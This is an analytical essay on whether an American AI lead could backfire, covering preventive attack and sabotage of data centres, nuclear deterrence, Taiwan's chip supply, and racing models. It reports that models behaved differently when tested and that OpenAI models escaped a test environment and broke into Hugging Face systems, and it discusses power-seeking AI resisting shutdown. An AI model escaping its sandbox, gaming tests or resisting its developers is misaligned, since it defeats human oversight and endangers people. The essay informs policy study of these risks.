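China has so far responded to American AI policy with export rules and blacklists. But if its leaders came to believe that AI would soon let the US overpower them, they might consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. They could fire missiles at American data centres, or hack a laboratory to ruin the model it is training. The US lead would have backfired if the attack, or the war that followed, reduced US security by more than the lead had increased it.

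### Why a promise of restraint may not keep the peace

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have kept. Suppose the US and China dispute something worth 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 15 units by fighting, whoever wins. War would leave each with 35 on average, so both would do better to take 50 each without fighting. To explain a war, we need to know why the two sides could not agree on such a deal or trust it to last.

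Sometimes both sides expect to win. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this more likely, because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already broken into its systems. Fearon suggests that the threat of hacking may instead make leaders hesitate to start a war, because they cannot be sure that their own systems will work. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House.

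The commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no higher authority can make it keep the promise. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A simple version of Fearon's model shows when it would. Let China be the declining side, and count everything as a share of what is at stake. If China waits, the two countries will bargain later, when the US is stronger. The US will then refuse any deal that gives it less than it could get by fighting, which is its chance of prevailing minus its cost of war. That sets a limit on what China can hope for:

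- Fighting now gives China its present chance of prevailing, minus China's cost of war.
- Waiting gives China at most its later chance of prevailing, plus the American cost of war.

China does better to attack if fighting now is worth more to it than the best deal it could get later. This means China attacks if the drop in its chance of winning is greater than the total losses both sides would suffer in a war. American losses count because the US would give up that much to avoid a war.

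Suppose an American lead in AI would cut China's chance of winning a war from 50% to 10%. If a war would destroy 30% of the value at stake, with each country bearing half the loss, China expects 35% from fighting now and at most 25% from waiting, so it attacks. If a war would destroy 60%, China expects 20% from fighting now and up to 40% from waiting, so it can do better by keeping the peace.

Even if war would do more damage, China will hold off only if it believes that the US will later offer it at least 20%, and a much stronger US could offer almost nothing. No later deal can prevent an attack if war would harm China little compared with its loss of power. If war would do more harm, peace depends on what China expects the US to do with its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore looks for ways the US could make promises of restraint believable.

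### How doubt weakens the motive

The example so far assumes that the American lead would certainly be decisive and that an attack would certainly stop it, but Chinese leaders could be sure of neither. Allowing for their doubts means multiplying the 40-point fall by the chance that the lead would be decisive and by the chance that an attack would stop it. If both chances are 50%, the 40 points shrink to 10, and war losses equal to 30% of the stake would be three times the expected gain from attacking.

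| Highest total cost at which an attack is worthwhile | Attack is 90% likely to stop the lead | 50% likely | 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is 90% likely to be decisive | 32% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% likely | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% likely | 7% | 4% | 2% |

A nuclear war could do both countries more harm than losing whatever they were fighting over, so no figure in the table would justify one. Sabotage is easier to justify because it risks less. If hacking an American laboratory had a 3% chance of starting a war that destroyed everything at stake, the expected loss would be about 3% of what was at stake, and China would have reason to try it in every case except the one in the bottom right corner. The same uncertainty that makes open war a bad choice for China still gives it reason to attack covertly, provided that such attacks seldom escalate.

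American officials faced a similar decision in 1963 and 1964, when China was about to test its first nuclear weapon. They sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, got no encouragement, and decided against attacking alone. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret nuclear programme, which suggests that an attack may not stop a rival for long.

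### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already keeps the great powers from trying to dominate one another by building superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, governments know that rivals would disable any such project before it succeeded, so none of them attempts one.

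On this account, China would have reason to act because the US could use a superintelligence to overpower it, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. US promises about how it would use its power would not address the danger of losing control.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a government to begin with espionage and then turn to covert sabotage, for example by using an insider to corrupt a model's training data. They compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. If covert methods failed, the government could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing is probably unnecessary, and they deny advocating attacks.

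In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US build AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a crash programme like this would backfire, because satellites would easily find the site, many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not simply wait for it to succeed. Such a race is attractive because the winner is expected to gain a decisive advantage, and that same expectation would give China its strongest reason to stop the programme.

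The scheme depends on governments knowing how far their rivals have got. A better training method, unlike a new missile silo, doesn't show up in satellite photographs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence, warns that AGI's arrival may not be a distinct or observable event. China might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also propose inspections in which an AI system examines a data centre's code and reports only whether it follows the rules, so that no human inspector sees trade secrets. But if China can read a laboratory's messages through one such flaw, it can probably also copy much of the laboratory's work, which gives it less reason to attack.

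Another objection is that American AI has no single point of failure. Companies keep copies of their models in many data centres, and their researchers would remember their methods after an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that large data centres hold most of the world's AI compute, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also not protect against disloyal insiders. These are good reasons to doubt that AI can be put out of reach of missiles, but they are a weaker answer to the point about dispersal. Three American companies are at the frontier, so China would have to disable all three and then keep them from recovering.

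Better computer security could make matters worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that if AI projects could resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments could improve their ability to watch and sabotage each other. American laboratories would then have to stay open to Chinese hackers, and it is hard to see how they could do that while protecting their models from terrorists, as Hendrycks and his co-authors also want.

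The most serious worry is that sabotage would escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* observes that the unpredictability of training gives saboteurs cover. That unpredictability could also make an ordinary fault look like an attack. Secrecy limits deterrence, because an attack cannot deter a government that does not know it happened. The paper proposes agreeing on the stages of escalation in advance, developing more kinds of cyberattack so that states don't need to use missiles, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

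Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, warns that clear limits let a rival safely go right up to them. He also notes that, instead of moving data centres away from cities, a government can put likely targets near civilians to make its threats of retaliation more believable. Remote data centres would make an attack less deadly but perhaps also more tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over relying on threats of preventive war.

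Mutual assured AI malfunction is a plausible description of what governments might do, since sabotage is cheap and states have used it before. But it is a much less reliable way of keeping the peace than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a project was a bid for dominance and whether anyone had sabotaged it.

### Who would be likeliest to attack

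In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash identify the factors that make preventive attacks more or less likely and use them to assess whether the development of AGI could tempt states into war. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they work through three scenarios. They find that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

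One plausible reason is that a state with AGI has seen what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent it has to guess. The state with the monopoly may also have better weapons. An American lead might therefore end in war because the US attacks, whereas the usual picture has China attacking. In advice published in August 2026, which Chinese planners can also read, CNAS recommends that the US run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

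The newsletter Import AI takes from the RAND research that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI, and points out that experts who warn officials how much AI could change the world may therefore be making war more likely. Beliefs about AI also mattered in a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which players responded to an imagined national security crisis over AGI. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This is modest evidence about what real officials would do, because players in an exercise risk nothing by being aggressive.

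Mueller gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it were losing the race to AGI. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, steal what they could, and put the technology to use faster than the Americans did. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. Following closely is a realistic strategy for China, which is only about seven months behind and already concentrates on applying AI.

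American military power probably deters a large attack, because crippling the US AI industry would take a great deal of open violence. Small attacks are harder to deter, because the US might not be able to prove who was responsible, or might not think a hacked data centre worth a war. Threatening to destroy Chinese data centres in return may not work either. Mueller thinks a state that is losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy a rival's more valuable ones. But attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage.

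In March 2026, during its war with the US, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is evidence that states will attack AI infrastructure in a war they are already fighting, but not that they will start a war because of AI.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

China's motive for a preventive attack depends on how much weaker it would become, and that depends largely on nuclear weapons. If China could still destroy American cities after falling far behind in AI, the US could not safely invade it or dictate terms to it, and a 40-point fall in its chance of prevailing would greatly overstate its loss. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a country. One is weapons that let it dominate rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrent, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid and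 other infrastructure. The other is the ability to cancel the deterrent as well, which would leave rivals at its mercy.

Fearon doubts that AI will eliminate any country's nuclear deterrent. To eliminate China's, the US would need either to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. Sensors, missiles and software would all have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the strike. If China had 100 mobile launchers and the US had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the US would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. On average, one would survive to retaliate.

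Missile defence faces similar problems. Missiles can change course at random, and even a superintelligence could not predict a random choice it had no way to observe. Attackers can add cheap decoys, or do without missiles by smuggling bombs into a country or sending them by underwater drone. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no American submarine hunter could reach them.

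Fearon uses North Korea as an example of what nuclear weapons can do. Its economy is tiny beside those of the US, China or South Korea, yet none of these countries can safely overthrow its government. Even if a lead in AI made the US economy several times larger, China would still be far better placed than North Korea is now. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring the kind of sudden military advantage that could justify a preventive attack or an all-out race.

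Fearon's case is weakest on how quickly China could respond. Launchers fail independently only if the US attacks them one by one, while a successful cyberattack on China's command system might disable many of them together. Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, and thinks China could prevent it by cutting its nuclear systems off from outside networks. But he accepts that how quickly China takes such countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. AI models can improve greatly in a year, which is much less time than it takes to develop a new class of submarine.

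Fearon makes a strong case that no American president could be confident of disarming China. Chinese leaders might still fear an American strike, and Fearon worries more about mutual fear in a crisis than about a planned first strike. Rendall and colleagues add that a state losing ground may be tempted to automate its decision to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders.

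An American lead in AI could therefore backfire even if it never threatens China's deterrent. China might respond by building more warheads, hiding some of them near American cities or keeping its missiles ready to fire at short notice, any of which would make a mistake more dangerous. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024. Much of that expansion came before AI models were militarily impressive, so AI is unlikely to have been the main cause.

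### How chips could affect a war over Taiwan

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and could attack it for reasons unrelated to AI. But TSMC makes most of the world's best chips there, including Nvidia's, so American chip policy could change what China would gain or lose by attacking.

The controls may make war more likely by making China less dependent on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, a war that wrecked those factories would have hurt China badly, and many Taiwanese called them a "silicon shield". In November 2024 the US ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips of the kind used in AI. China now has less to lose from a war, so under Fearon's condition a smaller motive could be enough for it to start one.

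China might also see Taiwan as the easiest place to attack the American lead. Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for generating electricity, and chip factories need constant power. A blockade could stop most production of Nvidia's chips within weeks, while China's less advanced factories kept running. China could then narrow the compute gap without attacking American territory, though only slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

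Critics of the controls can point to Japan in 1941. The US supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and cut it off that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Mueller cites Japan as a state that went to war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate about losing a race to AGI.

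Unlike Japan, which could pump oil from the wells it seized, China could not simply run TSMC's factories after an invasion. The factories depend on foreign chemicals, software, spare parts and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines there. An invasion would therefore deny the chips to the US without giving them to China. China is also less desperate than Japan was, because it still gets some American chips and makes more of its own each year.

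Defenders of the controls argue that they make war less likely by weakening China's army. Fearon offers some support for this, suggesting that if China got AI that greatly improved its targeting before the US did, it might use that AI to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American restraint could then encourage an invasion. He also guesses that AI will favour the defender once both sides have it, because an invading force has to expose itself to fire. The controls matter less if, as Bresnick concedes, much military AI can run without advanced chips.

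Selling chips to China could also deter an attack. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, so a Chinese developer that relies on the chip would lose its supply in a war over the island. But the benefit is small while Beijing discourages its companies from buying the H200.

Neither side has much direct evidence. No public record shows Chinese leaders judging an attack on Taiwan by its effect on the chip supply. War would also do enormous harm in other ways. A wargame report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes twelve games in which a Chinese invasion force faced defeat on the island. Chinese teams recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of them. In two of those seven, the American team withdrew and left China holding part of Taiwan, and in three it responded with nuclear attacks on what China valued most, such as its cities. Compared with harm on this scale, gaining or losing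 a chip supply is a small consideration. It seems more likely to influence when China acts, or whether it chooses a blockade over an invasion, than whether it acts at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the US to make its own advanced chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, though most of its production remains in Taiwan. As more production moves to the US, a blockade of Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, which gives China less reason to impose one. But the US may then be less willing to fight for Taiwan, as many Taiwanese fear. The move also creates a small commitment problem, because if Chinese leaders value the ability to cut off the US chip supply, they have more reason to use it before the new factories open than after.

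## How racing to superintelligence can endanger the country that races

Racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, could endanger the US even if China never attacked a data centre. American developers might lose control of a system they build, or a few Americans might use it to take over the country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should also expect these dangers to be severe.

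### Why the case for racing is also a case against it

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that advocates of a race make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours a race, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance" over those without it.

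If he is right, China has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the American one, so losing control of it would be at least as bad for the US as losing a war. The few people who directed the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the US had over China, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI, though they take no position on how likely that is overall. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. This could happen, for example, if AI systems began to design their own successors. Engineers would then have very little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked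 on a much stronger one.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because the US might also pull ahead gradually if it kept China short of compute for long enough. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders would see defeat coming and have plenty of time to spy on the project or attack it. A slow race might therefore lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of war.

As for democracy, they compare a superintelligence to a soldier, who should refuse illegal orders. It would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and a fast, secret project leaves the public no time to debate what those principles should be. A coup would not necessarily weaken the US against China, so the race would have backfired only if national security includes the survival of American democracy. But advocates usually justify the race as a defence of liberal democracy, and a race that ended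 democracy in the US would have failed by that standard.

The case against racing to superintelligence doesn't apply to simply wanting the US to stay ahead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman described in 2024 as still the dominant view in American politics. Someone can support a chip ban to slow Chinese weapons research without wanting the US to build superintelligence.

### The espionage dilemma

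If the US starts a superintelligence project and Chinese spies can copy its work, China keeps pace and the US gains no lasting lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Soviet Union stole key information even from the Manhattan Project. If Chinese spies can't copy the work, force may be China's only remaining way to avoid defeat. Tighter security could also backfire, because strict surveillance would put off talented researchers, and a project concentrated in a few guarded sites would be easier to destroy in one attack.

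They consider three reasons China might not try to stop a US project, and reject them all. Chinese leaders might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the US would have nobody to race against. The US might hide the project, but the power plants, chips and researchers it needs would reveal it. Or Chinese leaders might not intervene because they expect to win the race, but that would require a race so close that the US had no time to spare for safety.

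A stolen model still needs chips to run, which makes the dilemma less severe. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, expects that other states will not be far behind the US and that compute will be their main limit. If China stole a model but had a tenth of the US's compute, it could run about a tenth as many copies. The US would keep a real advantage, though perhaps not one large enough to make Chinese leaders desperate. Chip controls therefore make theft less damaging to the US, but controls that work too well would again give China a reason to attack.

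### Whether mutual restraint can last

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with scores, and higher scores are better for the state making the choice.

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

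Suppose the US thinks China will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint then gives the US 10p on average, while racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. With these scores, the US should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race, as long as it puts the chance of Chinese restraint above that threshold. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

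The scores are only illustrative, however, and the threshold is very sensitive to them.

| Change to the scores | How confident a state must be that the other will restrain itself |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| Racing alone pays 8 instead of 2 | 33% |
| Restraint alone pays −10 instead of 0 | 58% |
| Both of these changes | 85% |
| Racing alone pays more than 10 | No level of confidence is enough |

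If the payoff from racing alone is greater than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Whether racing alone could be worth that much depends on how dangerous the project is and how much a state values dominance. Suppose that the US has a 90% chance each of avoiding a war, keeping control of the AI and avoiding a coup, and that the outcome is worth nothing if it fails at any of these. It then has a 73% chance of succeeding at all three, so racing alone has an expected value above 10 if success is worth more than about 13.7. If each chance is only 50%, success has to be worth more than 80.

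The trust dilemma is realistic for a government that only wants to be safe, because it gains little from dominating a rival that is already holding back. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might value achieving it much more. Since the White House has declared a race for "global dominance", Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the US is playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would race even if China held back.

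The score for restraint alone is also open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman put it just one point below a mutual race because they think both would be disastrous. Someone who expects the US to win a race and survive it would score racing much higher than letting China win.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state races despite the danger. In it, the US is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing is half as risky as stopping, so the US races and accepts a 10% chance of human extinction. But if racing also had a 15% chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 23.5% and the US would do better to stop. Even without the risk of war, stopping would be better if an agreement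 could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, in which both sides race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. Each side compares deploying AI first with letting its rival deploy first. If the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad in both cases, it cancels out, and each side's choice depends only on who wins.

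The catastrophe is irrelevant to a state's decision to race only if its rival will build the system regardless. In the trust dilemma, one state's restraint can persuade the other to hold back too, which can prevent the catastrophe. Which model fits the US and China therefore depends on whether American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely.

### How a race makes AI harder to control

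Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that a race exposes the US to three risks: it could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but no earlier weapon could have escaped its owners and pursued its own goals.

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but this doesn't tell them why a model behaves that way. A model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to satisfy its testers could act identically in tests and differently when the stakes are real. Recent models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues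 cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI will knowingly break rules to earn a reward.

A superintelligence could be dangerous without being hostile. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a system with slightly wrong goals might resist its developers. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

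Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time, money and staff for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety, and favour the developers who worried least about it. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

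Having more developers adds risk even if all of them try to be careful, because the least cautious one determines whether a dangerous system is released. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

### When a lead makes the leader more careful

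*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much safety competitors would give up. Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

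A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind a rival winning, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − d, so its expected payoff from winning is at most s − d. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up will accept defeat as long as s is no more than d/e, so the leader sets its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d is greater than e.

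With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces that chance to 60%, and so does halving the enmity to 0.5. In theory, this is a good reason to extend the American lead, but provoking China could undo the benefit. If a chip ban doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

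Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. It rises to 67% if they know everyone's, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, favours openness for a different reason. She argues that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. A faster race could then be safer if governments could observe each other's progress. She concedes that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. Openness might also increase the risk of an accident, even as it reduces the risk of war.

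The percentages in *Racing to the Precipice* are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team can remove all risk by taking enough precautions, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that safe. It also has each team make only one decision, whereas real competitors can wait to see what happens before deciding.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a new technology and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. Until a state has mastered the technology, using a more powerful version raises both its chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster that harms both states. A disaster scores −1, winning scores 0 and losing scores −e, where e is again enmity but is always less than 1.

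In this model, a lead can make the race either safer or more dangerous. A state that is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind losing, will wait until it understands the technology better. But a state that hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on technology it does not understand. If waiting means certain defeat, while acting now gives a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, the state does better to gamble when its enmity (how much it hates losing) is above 0.5. If the chance of winning is only 2% and the risk of disaster is the same, that threshold rises to 0.83.

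China could take such a gamble if it joined a race, because it is only months behind and fears American dominance. In that case, poorly enforced chip controls might be the worst policy, since they could anger Chinese leaders without stopping China from competing. Stafford and colleagues advise against treating their results as a simple argument for widening or closing the gap. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, because higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

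They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with little enmity between the states, both always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is slightly higher, the state that is behind waits. Reducing that chance from 18% to 16% would raise the total risk because it would encourage more attempts. Larger safety improvements would still lower the total risk.

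### Whether AI companies are hurrying

AI companies seem to be spending less time on safety tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found in July that some testers had far less time to assess models before release, even though the models were becoming harder to assess.

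Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, because companies may have become better at testing. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but argues that if it were the full explanation, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say the companies may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

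AI companies have also weakened their safety promises. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. In July the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published reviewers' grades for AI companies. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

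There is also some evidence of caution. After the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work, and the leading companies signed a letter about pacing their progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released some models to selected partners first. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

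All this shows that competition is hurrying AI companies, but it doesn't show that the competition is with China. An American company that delayed a release would lose customers to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The rivalry with China probably does more harm by discouraging regulation than by hurrying companies directly. A law could slow all American companies at once, so that none fell behind the others. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of such laws, including the Trump administration, argue that the laws would let competitors get ahead.

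### Haste in the US military

The US military explicitly gives rivalry as a reason to move fast. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy in a January memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.

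Hegseth wants the armed forces to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". The 30-day target and shorter tests at AI companies mean that troops could be using a model before anyone has had time to find its faults.

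The memo also requires the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If a supplier cannot restrict how the armed forces use its AI, there is one fewer check on an official who wants to misuse it, for example to stage a coup, although the law still applies.

The memo proves that the department ordered its staff to hurry, but not that accidents have followed. Quick updates could improve safety by replacing faulty models sooner. The systems involved are far weaker than a superintelligence, so most failures would do limited damage.

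Former navy secretary Richard Danzig gave an early warning about this kind of haste in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He acknowledged the reasons for seeking better technology than any adversary, but wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security". He expected complex new technologies to bring accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, as nuclear weapons, aircraft and computer networks had done.

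In an example that Stafford and colleagues take from Danzig, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, while the military was rapidly moving from biplanes to jets. The deaths were terrible, but air power helped the US win the war, so the haste probably did not backfire.

Haste with nuclear weapons risked far more than a plane crash, because a mistaken launch could have destroyed the country. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with Washington. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start an unintended war.

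The case for speed is therefore much stronger for AI that schedules repairs than for AI that warns of a nuclear attack. Danzig himself has since called for more speed in some areas, saying in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but needed "to get out of bed".

### Whether an American lead could buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would give the US time to address worries about control. If American developers were well ahead, they could stop for a few months to do extra safety work and still finish first. The US could then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him with a model in which the leader is more careful when the runner-up is further behind.

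A leading American AI company's closest rival is usually another American company. A company can't use a seven-month lead over China to work on safety if an American rival would overtake it within weeks. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to make all the leading companies slow down together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They quote the president's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

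Rendall and colleagues also think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about China. His plan works only if China doesn't attack the US before it reaches superintelligence, and then either accepts American safety rules or loses a war whose damage the US can bear. They add that although Aschenbrenner fears superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, an American monopoly on it could also help a dictator in the US.

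### Whether a Chinese victory would be worse

Another defence of racing is that even a hurried American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, provided the US remained a liberal democracy. But whether the US should race also depends on how likely China is to build superintelligence if the US holds back, and on how much danger a hurried American project adds.

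The table extends Katzke and Futerman's example to show how these factors combine. It gives how bad Chinese dominance would have to be for racing to become the better choice, if losing control of AI counts as 100% bad and a Chinese project would have a 10% chance of losing control. It leaves out war and coups, both of which would strengthen the case for restraint.

| Chance that China builds superintelligence if the US does not | US has a 10% chance of losing control | US has a 30% chance of losing control |
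|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% as bad | Worse than losing control |
| 50% | 11% as bad | 56% as bad |
| 100% | Any worse than American dominance | 22% as bad |

If China is certain to build superintelligence and would be no more careful than the US, even a slight preference for American dominance justifies racing. If China probably won't build it and haste makes the American project much more dangerous, racing makes sense only for someone who would rather risk extinction than live under Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

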